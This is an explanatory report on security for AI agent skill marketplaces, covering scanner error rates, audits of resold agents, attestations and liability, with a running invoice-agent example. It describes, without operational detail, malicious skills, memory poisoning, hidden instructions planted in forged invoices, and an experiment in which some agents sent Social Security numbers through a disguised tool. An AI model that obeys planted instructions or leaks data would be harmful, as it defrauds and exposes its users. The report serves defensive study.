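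This result is good evidence that most warnings are false alarms. But the 2,887 skills had been flagged by two scanners the researchers chose, so 0.52% isn't the share of the marketplaces' own warnings that held up. The sample also left out ClawHub, the site with the highest rate, because its skills don't come with a GitHub repository.

The test could also clear some malicious skills. It counted a case as suspicious only if the repository itself looked suspicious, so a harmful skill in an otherwise ordinary project could pass. The model received at most three code files from each repository, and 100 lines of each. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged them all harmless, but the sample is so small that the true share of harmful ones could still be as high as about 15%. But the test cost only about one US cent per skill, so a marketplace could easily afford to add it.

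ClawHub's own records show a similar pattern. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills at the end of May. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one. Most of the warnings came from NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which reads a skill's instructions and looks for excessive powers.

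ClawHub's final verdict combines these results with other information, such as where the skill came from. ClawHub classed 37.8% of the skills as suspicious and 206 of them, or 0.3%, as malicious. Of those 206, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14, while 50 had no flag from any of the three scanners. These figures show how the tools differ but not which was right, because a language model made the final verdicts and no human has confirmed them for the published data.

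On ClawHub, the verdict "suspicious" means that users should look more closely at a skill before trusting it. Even a skill published by a known OpenClaw maintainer received this verdict, because it could take commands through the messaging service Telegram without properly disclosing this. Such warnings are useful, but people may well stop reading them when more than a third of listings carry one.

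Scanner results can also change quickly. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in *Context Matters*' data from March, and about 8% in Koc and colleagues' data from the end of May. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from the scanner, the skills or the way each team counted.

### Why a good scanner can be wrong most of the time

A scanner with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if malicious skills are rare. For example, a hypothetical scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would produce more false alarms than correct flags if fewer than about 5,300 of 100,000 skills were malicious.

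If 0.16% of 100,000 skills are malicious, which was the lowest measured rate, the scanner catches 144 of the 160 malicious skills and wrongly flags 4,992 harmless ones. Only about 3% of its warnings are then correct. If 11.9% are malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub at the start of February, the scanner catches 10,710 of the 11,900 malicious skills and wrongly flags 4,405 harmless ones, so about 71% of its warnings are correct.

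The scanner is equally good in both cases, so an operator needs some idea of how common malicious skills are to choose a sensible response to a warning. Blocking every flagged skill might be reasonable during an attack like the one in February, but in a quiet month it would block about 35 legitimate skills for every malicious one.

A skill that passes the scan is fairly safe in the quiet month, when about one in 6,000 unflagged skills is malicious. During the attack, the scanner misses 1,190 malicious skills, so about one in 70 unflagged skills is malicious and a pass is weaker evidence of safety.

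Human reviewers could sort the real threats from the false alarms, but checking all 5,136 warnings at ten minutes each would take 856 hours. A second scanner would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 34% of the skills that both scanners flagged would be malicious, up from 3% with one scanner. However, only 81% of the malicious skills would be flagged by both, and the share could easily be lower in practice because real scanners look for different things.

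### Scanners on a benchmark

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured these error rates directly by testing nine scanning tools, some in more than one mode, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The malicious skills included 703 collected from the wild and 27 from other tools' test sets. A language model created the other 3,214, all of which had attacks that worked in an isolated environment.

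The last column below applies each tool's error rates to a marketplace where 0.16% of skills are malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged | Share of warnings that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
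| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

Sentry's scanner missed only 64 malicious skills in the benchmark but wrongly flagged 937 harmless ones. Half of the benchmark's skills were malicious, so 80.5% of the scanner's warnings were correct. In an ordinary marketplace, where malicious skills are much rarer, more than 99% of its warnings would be wrong. VirusTotal missed more than three-quarters of the malicious skills in the benchmark but wrongly flagged only four harmless ones. About 26% of its warnings would be correct in an ordinary marketplace, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only four false alarms.

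VirusTotal does much better against attacks that criminals have actually used. It caught 87.9% of the 703 skills found in the wild, because most delivered conventional malware. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills. Some of the antivirus engines may also have known the malware already, which would inflate the detection rate.

ClawHub therefore has good reason to use VirusTotal against campaigns like the one in February, but relying on it alone would be risky. An attacker could steal the joinery's money without a virus, using a skill that makes the agent report the wrong account number. AI-Infra-Guard, one of the better scanners overall, caught only 35.8% of the skills that put false or biased content into an agent's answers. Sentry caught more than 91% of each kind of attack, but it also raised the many false alarms mentioned earlier.

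Guo and colleagues also tried adding two older tools to Sentry's scanner, one designed for ordinary software packages and one for manipulative prompts. When a warning from any of the three was enough to flag a skill, they caught every malicious skill but also flagged 99.6% of the harmless ones. Requiring all three to agree cut false alarms to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but the tools caught only about 36% of the malicious skills. Guo and colleagues argue that a scanner has to analyze a skill's code and instructions together, because the same command can be harmless in one skill and an attack in another.

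### What happens after approval

A June 2026 test showed that a listing can change after passing review (Constantin, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, 2026).

Operators therefore need to keep checking tools after approving them. When OpenAI's daily scan finds a problem with a changed tool, the directory keeps the old, approved description until the publisher fixes it or wins an appeal. But the tool runs on the publisher's server, so OpenAI can't stop the code from changing. Anthropic scans each new version of a plugin, and if one fails the security scan, later versions must wait until a reviewer clears the plugin. Repeated checks work best when the operator controls the copy that users receive. *Context Matters* found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that depended on seven abandoned repositories, which a stranger could have taken over. The researchers reserved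 the account names to prevent this. ClawHub is less exposed because it hosts its own copies.

Limited permissions reduce the damage when every check fails. If the joinery's agent can read one mailbox folder and draft payments but not approve them, even a malicious version can't empty the account by itself, though it could still show the bookkeeper a forged account number. The bank or the agent's software has to enforce these limits. A permission that a publisher only declares, as on ClawHub, doesn't stop a script from opening other files, but it helps an honest publisher inform users and gives auditors something to compare with the code.

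Marketplaces can remove skills quickly once somebody reports a problem. Vercel and GitHub acted within hours on the malicious skills that Zenity reported in the summer. By then the skills had been harmful for about three weeks, so faster detection would have helped much more than faster removal.

Microsoft runs a marketplace of extensions for VS Code, a program for writing software. According to Novaknown, it scans every extension for malware, and when it blocks one, it removes it from users' machines as well as from the marketplace. Anthropic says that when a publisher delists a plugin, existing users stop getting updates and may lose their copy. An operator that can delete software remotely can also delete it by mistake, and the joinery could lose its invoice agent on the last day of the month. Disabling the agent and telling the user why would often be safer than deleting it without notice.

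Users also need to hear about a removal, because they may have to change passwords or check old payments. The published rules are much clearer about notifying publishers than users. ClawHub emails a publisher when a scan labels a version malicious, and the publisher can download the results. Neither ClawHub's moderation page nor OpenAI's plugin guidelines mention a similar message to people who have already installed the skill or plugin. A useful notice would tell the joinery which versions were harmful, when it installed them and what they could access. An operator that keeps installation records could easily send one.

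### Open publishing or a curated catalogue?

Open publishing takes a small publisher very little effort. Someone who has written a useful skill can put it on ClawHub the same day, and the site approves it automatically if the scan comes back clean, as OpenClaw explained when it introduced the scans. Many publishers list only one skill, so getting approved often has to be worth the work for a single product.

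Getting listed in the curated directories mainly takes time. For a plugin with a tool server, OpenAI asks for a verified identity, a demonstration video, eight test cases and four web pages, including a privacy policy and terms of service. A two-person company could manage this for a product it sells, but a hobbyist might not bother. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a plugin to Anthropic, which doesn't charge for listings or offer anyone a faster review.

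Curation also gives operators power over businesses that may compete with them. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for plugins that do something its own products can't. If OpenAI added a feature to ChatGPT that matched invoices with orders, the joinery's supplier might lose its place in the directory. The guidelines also rule out unofficial connectors to other companies' services, which protects users but lets an accounting company decide who may build on its software. Anthropic reserves the right to remove any listing for any reason.

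Outsiders can check an open registry far more easily than a company-run store. Most counts of malicious skills come from registries whose contents researchers could download in bulk, and operators have acted on the results. The two catalogues that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied eventually removed all 157 skills that the researchers had confirmed as malicious. But the researchers had to find those skills first, and nobody knows how many others stayed up because no one reported them. A company-run store isn't always more responsive, as Rodriguez and colleagues found when they reported rule-breaking custom GPTs to OpenAI.

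The best argument for curation is that it makes it harder for banned publishers to return. An attacker who loses a GitHub account can use another, but a verified identity is harder to replace. This should make large-scale attacks rarer in curated directories, but no one seems to have counted the malicious plugins in OpenAI's or Anthropic's directory, so the effect is unconfirmed.

Marketplaces can get some of the benefit without excluding newcomers by limiting daily submissions, which would affect hardly any honest publishers. Anthropic limits each organisation to ten a day. At that rate, the two accounts behind most of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* would have needed about a month to upload their 569 skills, giving ClawHub more time to notice.

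An operator could also let anyone publish but require identity checks and human review only for add-ons that can reach money, passwords or private files. This would spare most hobbyists the paperwork and let reviewers focus on the add-ons that could do the most harm. It works only if the agent's software keeps all other add-ons from reaching those things, because a spelling skill that can open any file on the bookkeeper's computer is as dangerous as an invoice skill.

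## How can an agent be audited when it passes from one party to another?

An audit covers one agent in one set-up, and a sale usually changes the set-up. Suppose a kitchen-fitting firm has used the invoice agent for a year and is closing down. It offers its working copy to the joinery, which buys from many of the same timber suppliers. That copy would contain much more than a fresh installation from the marketplace, and some of the extra material could do harm.

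### What changes hands

| What passes to the joinery | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Exceptions that suited the old owner stay in force, such as skipping checks on a favourite supplier |
| Code, including skills and scripts | It contains unrepaired faults, or a script that still sends copies of invoices to the seller |
| Model version | The joinery's account runs a different model from the one the seller tested |
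| Stored memory | It holds personal data about the seller's customers, or a false account number |
| Credentials | The seller or a former employee keeps a working copy |
| Permissions | The agent can approve payments because the seller once allowed it |
| Connected services | Data still goes to an account the seller controls, or the service stops when the seller's subscription ends |
| Past records | Logs are incomplete, or full of other people's bank details |

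Memory is probably the easiest of these to overlook. An agent may save text from an email or a web page and put it back into the model's prompt weeks later, and the model can then treat it as a trusted instruction. If a fraudster once told the kitchen fitter's agent that a supplier had changed banks, the joinery could receive the fraudster's account number along with the agent. Wiping the memory would solve this, but it would remove much of the reason for buying a used agent. The bookkeeper could instead export the list of suppliers, confirm each account number by phone and load only the confirmed entries.

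The buyer of an agent needs to replace its credentials even if the seller is honest, because anyone who has copied them can still use them. Agents often sign in with access tokens, which are pieces of data that let software into an account without a password. The US standards agency, NIST, finalised guidelines on protecting tokens in September (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They are for federal agencies and cloud companies, but a small firm that takes over an agent also has to revoke old tokens.

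If the joinery licenses the agent instead of buying it, and the publisher keeps running it, nobody can remove the publisher's access without ending the service. The auditor then has to find out what the publisher can see and change.

### What an auditor can learn from each level of access

An auditor who can see only the agent's outputs can send it invoices and compare its answers with the correct ones. This measures accuracy on the kinds of invoice tested. To be 95% confident that the agent misreads fewer than one invoice in a thousand, the auditor would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row, which is the number of bills the joinery gets in fifteen months. No practical number of tests would rule out hidden behaviour that starts on a particular date or when a particular supplier's name appears.

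The configuration shows the auditor the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and model version. An instruction to skip the order check would be obvious here, though a test on ordinary invoices might never reveal it. But a configuration doesn't prove that the model follows its instructions or that a tool matches its description.

An auditor can determine what a tool is able to do from its code, and what the agent did for its last owner from its logs. The logs are only as reliable as the program that wrote them, and the seller may have deleted some. An auditor who can watch the running system can also see which data the agent sends and where, but only while watching.

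A publisher that won't show its code to every customer may still show it to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement. This is one of the better reasons to use an outside auditor for a remote service, because the joinery would see little more than the service's outputs.

### Skills that are risky only together

An auditor who examines skills one at a time can miss dangers that arise when an agent combines them. One skill might read bank details from a joinery's accounts, and another might post text to a web address. Each is reasonable by itself, but an agent with both could post the bank details. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since twenty skills have more than a million combinations.

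*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for auditing skills. The tool first looks for malicious patterns and compares what each skill's documentation declares with what its code does. It then labels each skill's risky outputs, such as passwords or unchecked text from the internet, and the sensitive actions it takes with its input, such as running commands or sending data elsewhere. Nine preset rules define which pairs of labels are dangerous. The work grows in proportion to the number of skills, whereas the work of searching every combination would double with each added skill.

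Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe on the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub in March 2026. It approved 9.9% with no findings and 59.8% with minor ones. It marked the other 30.4% as conditional, a verdict for low-risk discrepancies and findings that need manual review. They conclude that over 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit, but this counts every skill with a minor finding as a failure.

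SkillProbe also found 499 skills with at least one risky link, all in a single network with 75,373 connections. The network is less alarming than it looks because the researchers connected any two skills that had the same type of risk, whether or not one could pass anything to the other. About 255 skills with the same type of risk would alone produce some 32,000 connections. SkillProbe inferred the risks from its rules and did not carry out the attacks, so a flagged pair is worth testing live but is only weak evidence of actual danger.

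The verdicts also depended on which AI model did the auditing. On the same twenty skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved 55% and GPT-5.2-Codex approved 95%. All eight models in the comparison agreed on at least one skill, which they marked as conditional. The large audit used Nex-N1, which had approved 90% of the twenty, so a stricter model might have flagged many more of the 2,500. A seller who can choose the auditing model can choose a lenient one, so an audit report should name the model.

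### Faults in the program that runs the agent

Skills depend on a larger program, the runtime, which assembles the model's prompts, calls tools, stores memory and checks permissions. If the runtime executes a skill's setup script before checking whether the user has allowed it, an otherwise harmless skill can cause damage, and an audit of the skill would find nothing wrong.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited the source code of OpenClaw's runtime. The researchers collected 446 publicly disclosed flaws, wrote search rules based on the 229 published before April 2026, and tested the rules on the 217 published later. They ran two general-purpose code scanners with and without the rules. The rules raised the share of later flaws found from 21.7% to 66.8% for Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% for CodeQL. The scoring was generous, because a flaw counted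 as found if the scanner raised any warning in a file that the developers had changed to fix it.

The rules worked much less well as a practical way to inspect the whole program. On the version of 5 June 2026, the two scanners raised 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The researchers checked 25 from each and found only three correct in each batch, or 12%. They chose the sample to cover many different rules, so 12% is a rough guide to the overall rate. At ten minutes a warning, checking even the shorter list would take about 580 hours, which no buyer of an invoice agent would pay for. A few narrow rules produced all six correct warnings, so an auditor with a limited budget could start with those.

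An auditor also can't tell from source code what the owner intended. The rules did poorly on incomplete block lists, because a list with a missing entry looks like a correct one to anybody who doesn't know what belongs on it. Similarly, no scanner could work out that only the bookkeeper may approve the joinery's payments, so somebody has to tell the auditor.

Audits of a runtime go out of date quickly. OpenClaw published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. The joinery therefore needs to know which version the auditor examined and whether anyone has installed the fixes since.

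### Checking where the data goes

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that lets ordinary users check whether a running agent follows its privacy policy. Four language models each convert the policy into a structured list of what data the company may collect, how it may use the data, who may receive it and how long the company may keep it. AudAgent keeps the types of data that at least three of the models agree on. It then checks the traffic between the agent, its model and its outside tools for personal data and warns the user about anything the policy doesn't permit. It can also block the transfer. In the researchers' tests, AudAgent added about half a second or less to each task.

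In one experiment, researchers gave made-up US Social Security numbers to four agents, built on Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek. All four refused to look up a number with a web search tool. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one that saved text to a file, only the GPT-4o agent still refused. The DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, while the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead. The models are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the experiment shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on a tool's description.

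None of the four providers' privacy policies specifically protected Social Security numbers, so an agent can follow its policy and still do something its user would strongly object to. Zheng and colleagues added their own rule to block these numbers. The joinery could also write its own rule, that bank details may go only to its bank and its accounting system. Checking the agent against that rule would be more useful than checking compliance with a vague policy.

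A clean result from AudAgent is only mildly reassuring, because the tool found 75% of the personal data in one set of 100 test prompts and 52% in a harder set of 100 samples. It also needs the agent's controlling program to run on the user's own machine. If the invoice agent sends a bill to a remote service, AudAgent can detect that the bill was sent, but not what the service does with it.

### Attestations that other people can check

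If every buyer had to repeat all this work, few would bother. Mittal, whose paper applies the lemons problem to agents, proposes that buyers share results through attestations, which are signed statements by third parties of what they tested and found. An agent's listing might include a claim that the agent summarises certain contract clauses correctly 91% of the time, with lower accuracy on documents over about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words). The claim would include the name of the test, its size and date, and the version of the underlying system, and would expire after thirty days.

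The attester would publish a transcript of the test and enough detail for anyone to repeat it. Mittal likens the attester to a notary, whose work others can check, rather than a judge, whose opinion they must accept. The attestations would go into a public log that nobody can edit undetected. This log would be modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that confirm websites' identities. Some companies that issue these certificates had been compromised, and the logs let outsiders spot certificates that should never have been issued.

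A change to the underlying model would invalidate the old evidence and require a new test. This works if the publisher announces the change or the software can detect it. A publisher who secretly switches to a cheaper model can keep the old version number, and buyers would have to repeat the tests themselves to catch the switch.

Attesters could also put up a bond, which they would forfeit to a harmed customer if a re-run showed that they had inflated a result. The bond has to be large if re-runs are rare. For example, if an auditor can earn €5,000 for a flattering report and one false report in ten gets exposed, the bond would need to exceed €50,000 to make lying unprofitable. A bond that size might keep small, honest auditors out of the market.

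The terms of a bond also need to allow for chance variation in test scores. An agent that is right 91% of the time would usually score between about 87% and 95% on 200 fresh cases. An attester who reported 91% in good faith shouldn't lose the bond because a second test came out at 88%.

### Does this only move trust to the auditor?

A buyer who can't judge an agent may not be able to judge an auditor either. Mittal has a good reply to this problem when anyone can repeat the tests, because an auditor who invents results risks exposure. Buyers can also compare an auditor's predictions with their own experience and stop trusting auditors who are regularly too optimistic. If an auditor turns out to be corrupt, buyers can go back to testing agents themselves, which is slower and more expensive but no worse than having no auditors.

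The reply leaves several problems unsolved, most of which Mittal acknowledges. A publisher and an auditor can still profit from a false report until enough customers notice. Re-running tests costs money, and each buyer would prefer that somebody else paid. An auditor can also run a test honestly but choose easy cases for it. The joinery could see from the log that 200 invoices went through correctly, but it would have to look at the invoices themselves to see that none was handwritten.

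A publisher can also tune an agent to pass public tests. Secret tests avoid this, but outsiders can't repeat them. An auditor could publish a digital fingerprint of a secret test beforehand and release the questions once the attestation expires. Outsiders could then confirm that the auditor had not swapped the questions, though only after customers had relied on the result. This wouldn't work for tests that use the joinery's real invoices, which contain other firms' bank details.

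### Certificates on offer in 2026

AIUC-1 is the scheme closest to an audit of an individual agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. It has more than fifty controls, on matters such as data leaks, hidden instructions and unauthorised actions. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the scheme's first auditor, the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps and helps the company fix them. It then tests the agent, and an accredited auditor assesses the evidence. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says the process includes reviewing production code, configuration and logs, and testing the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. If that is right, AIUC-1 uses every level of access described above.

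AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits, which suits a product whose behaviour can change over time. A company listed in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of security assurances can display its AIUC-1 certification there for buyers to check.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent, tools and data flows the audit covers. He advises buyers to check that scope and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Scope matters in a transfer because an AIUC-1 audit assesses a particular deployment, and the joinery's copy would have new accounts, new instructions and perhaps a new model. The seller's certificate would be useful evidence about the original agent, but it wouldn't cover the joinery's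 copy.

ISO/IEC 42001 is better established, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI. UL's *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) exclude certification of any separate product or application. A publisher with this certificate may have sensible procedures and still sell an agent that misreads invoices. A companion standard from ISO (2025) sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. According to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, these rules cover auditors' skills, independence and confidentiality.

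Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) would go further and make audits compulsory. In *ColorEcosystem*, they propose an agent store where an authoritative third party must approve every agent before it goes on sale. They concede that such a body would be hard to set up quickly, and suggest that a group of manufacturers could run a shared audit system in the meantime.

For most agents, buyers have only the information that the developer publishes. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of thirty prominent agents, found that most developers disclose little about safety or evaluations. Small publishers on an open registry probably disclose even less.

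### Identifying the agent

An attestation is useless if nobody can tell which agent it describes. Copies and later versions of an agent can share its name, so a useful identifier would specify the version and its owner, and show when either had changed. Existing registries do part of this. For example, ClawHub records version numbers, and A2A agent cards give a remote agent's name and address.

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is working on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks, among other things, what information an agent's identity needs to include. NIST (2026) took comments on the paper until 2 April, including on auditing and on non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence so that no one can later deny an action. Biometric Update's *NIST concept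 paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim of tracing each action to an agent and then to the person who gave it authority. After a sale, such a record could show whether the kitchen fitter or the joinery was in charge of the agent when it prepared a bad payment.

The work is still at an early stage. NIST followed the concept paper with a series of blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in late October. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less duplication than one might expect between the W3C, which sets standards for the web, and the IETF, which sets them for the internet. Flanagan also names six other bodies with AI standards work under way, besides various industry groups. Even a finished identity standard would establish only who an agent is and who answers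 for it, not whether the agent is honest or competent.

### Who pays the auditor?

Under AIUC-1, the company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor. Auditors compete for repeat business from the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be quick and lenient. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose income from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

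AIUC also has conflicts of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants fix problems, tests the results, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The founders argue that the insurance keeps them honest, since AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is reasonable for risks that the policies cover, but AIUC has less reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and does no consulting, which removes one conflict of interest, but AIUC still runs the technical tests on systems it has just helped to repair.

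An auditor paid by the buyer has better incentives, but the cost is hard to justify for a cheap product. If an audit cost €3,000 and the agent €50 a month, the joinery would pay as much for the audit as for five years of the agent. Several buyers could share an audit, but each would be tempted to wait for the others to pay.

If a marketplace charged every publisher a fee and assigned auditors at random, auditors would have little reason to please a particular publisher. They might still want to please the marketplace, which earns more when it has more listings. The marketplace could help counter this by publishing how often the agents each auditor approved later failed.

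### A transfer audit for the invoice agent

The joinery could hire a local IT consultant for a day or two and do the rest itself. A sensible order would be:

1. The kitchen fitter provides a written list of everything in the table at the start of this section, with version numbers, known faults, earlier audits and the names of everyone who still has access. If nobody can say which model produced the earlier test results, the joinery should ignore those results.
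2. The joinery decides what to leave behind. It takes the instructions and skills, and a list of suppliers that the bookkeeper has checked by phone. The consultant can read the old logs at the kitchen fitter's office, so the joinery never holds another firm's bank details.
3. The consultant installs the agent on a separate computer with invented accounts and compares its files with the publisher's originals. Any difference should match a change that the seller disclosed. The consultant then lists what each skill can read and send, and tries out any pair that could leak bank details.
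4. The joinery opens its own account with each connected service and creates new credentials. The kitchen fitter cancels the old ones, and the consultant tries a few to make sure they no longer work. Changing a password may not be enough, because some tokens keep working after the password changes.
5. The bookkeeper gives the agent access to one mailbox folder and lets it draft payments but not approve them. The bank enforces the second limit.
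6. The agent processes 200 old invoices and 20 forged ones, using the model and instructions that the joinery will use in practice. The owner sets the pass mark beforehand.
7. The consultant signs a short report giving the versions, tests, results, expiry date and who paid for the work.

A pass mark strict enough to reject inaccurate agents can also reject accurate ones. If the joinery accepts up to two misread invoices in 200, an agent that misreads 5% has less than a 1% chance of passing, but an agent that misreads only 1% would still fail about a third of the time. The owner might therefore allow a second attempt with different invoices.

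The forged invoices should include a changed account number, a duplicate bill and a page with hidden instructions for the agent. Even if the agent catches all 20, it could miss as many as one in seven similar forgeries, because 20 is a small sample. The bookkeeper should therefore keep phoning suppliers whose bank details change.

The joinery won't need to repeat the whole audit every time something changes:

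| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model changes, or the monthly re-run of old invoices gives different answers | The acceptance test, including the forgeries |
| A skill or the runtime gets an update | The file comparison and a shorter acceptance test |
| Someone adds a skill, tool or permission | The check for risky combinations and the permission limits |
| The publisher or a connected service gets a new owner | The disclosure, and the replacement of any credentials the old owner held |
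| Someone edits the instructions | The tests that the edit could affect |
| A payment goes wrong, or someone reports a security flaw | The parts involved, with the agent switched off until the consultant has finished |
| The report expires | The full audit |

Routine edits are the easiest of these events to miss. When the office manager tells the agent to skip the order check on bills under €200, she should test it with a forged €190 bill before anyone relies on the new rule.

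## Who pays when a bought agent causes harm?

After the invoice agent has worked for several months without a mistake, the joinery's owner lets it pay bills without the bookkeeper's approval. A fraudster breaks into the timber supplier's email account, copies a real bill, changes the bank account number and sends it to the joinery. The agent finds a matching order and pays €40,000 to the fraudster. By the time the supplier asks for its money, the fraudster's bank account is empty.

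A local IT consultant had set up the agent. To save the bookkeeper phone calls, the consultant had told it to accept new bank details sent from a supplier's usual email address.

The fraudster owes the money back, but the joinery may never find out who the fraudster is. Paying a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt to a supplier, so the joinery has to pay the €40,000 again and then look for someone to recover the loss from. It could ask the supplier to share the loss if the supplier had protected its email badly, but the joinery would have to prove that.

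The bank might also be responsible. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before they send a transfer, and a bank that skips the check may have to refund the payment. If the bank reported a mismatch and the agent paid anyway, the joinery is unlikely to recover the money from the bank.

### What each party knew, controlled and promised

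| Party | What it knew | What it controlled | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joinery (deployer) | How it deals with its suppliers | Whether a person approves payments | To pay the supplier |
| Software company (publisher) | Its own test results | The agent's code, instructions and updates | Whatever the listing and contract state |
| IT consultant (customiser) | The firm's suppliers and habits | The rule about new bank details | To do the work with reasonable skill |
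| Model provider | Known weaknesses of the model | Training, and when to replace the model | Usually nothing to the joinery directly |
| Marketplace operator | Scan results and complaints | Whether the agent stays listed | What its terms of use state, usually very little |

No one in the table could have seen the whole problem. The publisher may not have known about the consultant's rule, and the consultant may not have known how easily the model accepts a convincing email. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern across AI supply chains. The company that trains a model knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it. Customisers adapt the model for the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. The firm using the agent knows its own business best but may never hear about faults introduced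 earlier in the chain.

This can happen even when no one hides anything. Suppliers do keep some risks confidential for commercial reasons, but they may also not know about a risk they have created, or the risk may appear only when one company's product is combined with another's. The consultant's rule might have been safe with a model that questioned a sudden change of bank, and the model might have been safe without the rule.

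Reed and colleagues want regulators to divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the firm using the agent remaining primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI to such firms, funded the research. Although they are writing about duties to regulators, their criteria are still a sensible way to think about compensation. But a court would first ask whether the joinery has a legal claim against each party.

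### Why the agent itself can't owe the money

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control, as a lawyer does for a client. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law and economists' work on principals and agents to analyse AI agents, but does not claim that agency law applies directly to software.

The comparison is useful because employers face the same asymmetric information about job applicants as buyers do about agents. Instructions to both employees and agents are also incomplete. For example, "Pay our suppliers' bills" doesn't specify whether the agent may send a familiar supplier's payment to an unfamiliar account.

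Human agents have duties that help fill these gaps. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, they must interpret instructions reasonably, tell the principal important facts and, in some circumstances, ask for clarification. A human clerk who noticed the new account number should have mentioned it to the owner before sending €40,000. A developer could design an AI agent to meet the same duties, so that it stops and asks in that situation.

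The comparison fails when the joinery wants its money back. Under the Restatement, only people, organisations, governments and other entities with legal capacity can be agents. Software has no such capacity, so the invoice agent can't owe the joinery a duty or be sued for breaking one. It also has no money of its own to repay the joinery.

Punishing the agent would be pointless too. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's observation that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer could design an agent to value its own funds, but it would then have a conflict of interest whenever it handled somebody else's, which is one of the problems agency law exists to solve. The invoice agent was bad at recognising fraud, not disloyal to the joinery, and a penalty wouldn't have made it better.

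Applying agency law too literally could also reward carelessness. Whether a principal is liable for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has over the agent. Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's warning that companies could escape liability under this rule by leaving their AI programs uncontrolled.

Kolt prefers another part of agency law, which makes principals liable for their own negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule could apply to the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, examine how this might apply in the United States. A firm that chose its first agent carelessly could face a claim for negligent selection. If that agent then hired other agents for parts of the task, a claim for negligent supervision would fit better.

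These rules mainly protect outsiders. If the invoice agent had sent the timber supplier's confidential details to the fraudster, who then robbed the supplier, the supplier could argue that the joinery had chosen or supervised the agent badly. But in the forged-bill case, the joinery is the victim, and its poor supervision weakens its claim against anyone else.

Agency law might help the joinery in one way. The publisher is a company, so it can be an agent in law even though its software can't. If it runs the AI agent on its own servers and pays bills on the joinery's behalf, the joinery could argue that the company took on an agent's duty of care. The publisher would probably point to a contract clause describing it as an independent supplier of software. Gabison and Xian note that courts classify such relationships by looking at both the contract and the control a principal actually exercises.

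### What the contracts promise

The joinery should start with its contracts, because contract law can compensate a business for lost money. It probably has contracts with the publisher, the consultant and the marketplace operator. It may have none with the model provider if the publisher buys access to the model and resells it as part of the agent. The joinery would then usually have to claim against the publisher, which might in turn claim against the model provider.

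The joinery has a much better case if the listing included a specific claim, such as "Compares every account number with your supplier records", and the agent didn't do this. A claim like "Handles your bills intelligently" is too vague for the seller to breach.

The terms usually disclaim much of what the listing offers. Software under the MIT licence, which many free software projects use, is provided "as is", "without warranty of any kind". Someone who downloads a free invoice skill on those terms can expect very little from its author.

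The terms for paid products often cap damages. OpenAI's December 2024 US terms of use for individuals limit the company's liability to $100 or the last twelve months' fees for the service, whichever is greater. If the joinery pays the publisher €50 a month under a similar clause, the cap is €600, which would leave €39,400 of the loss uncovered.

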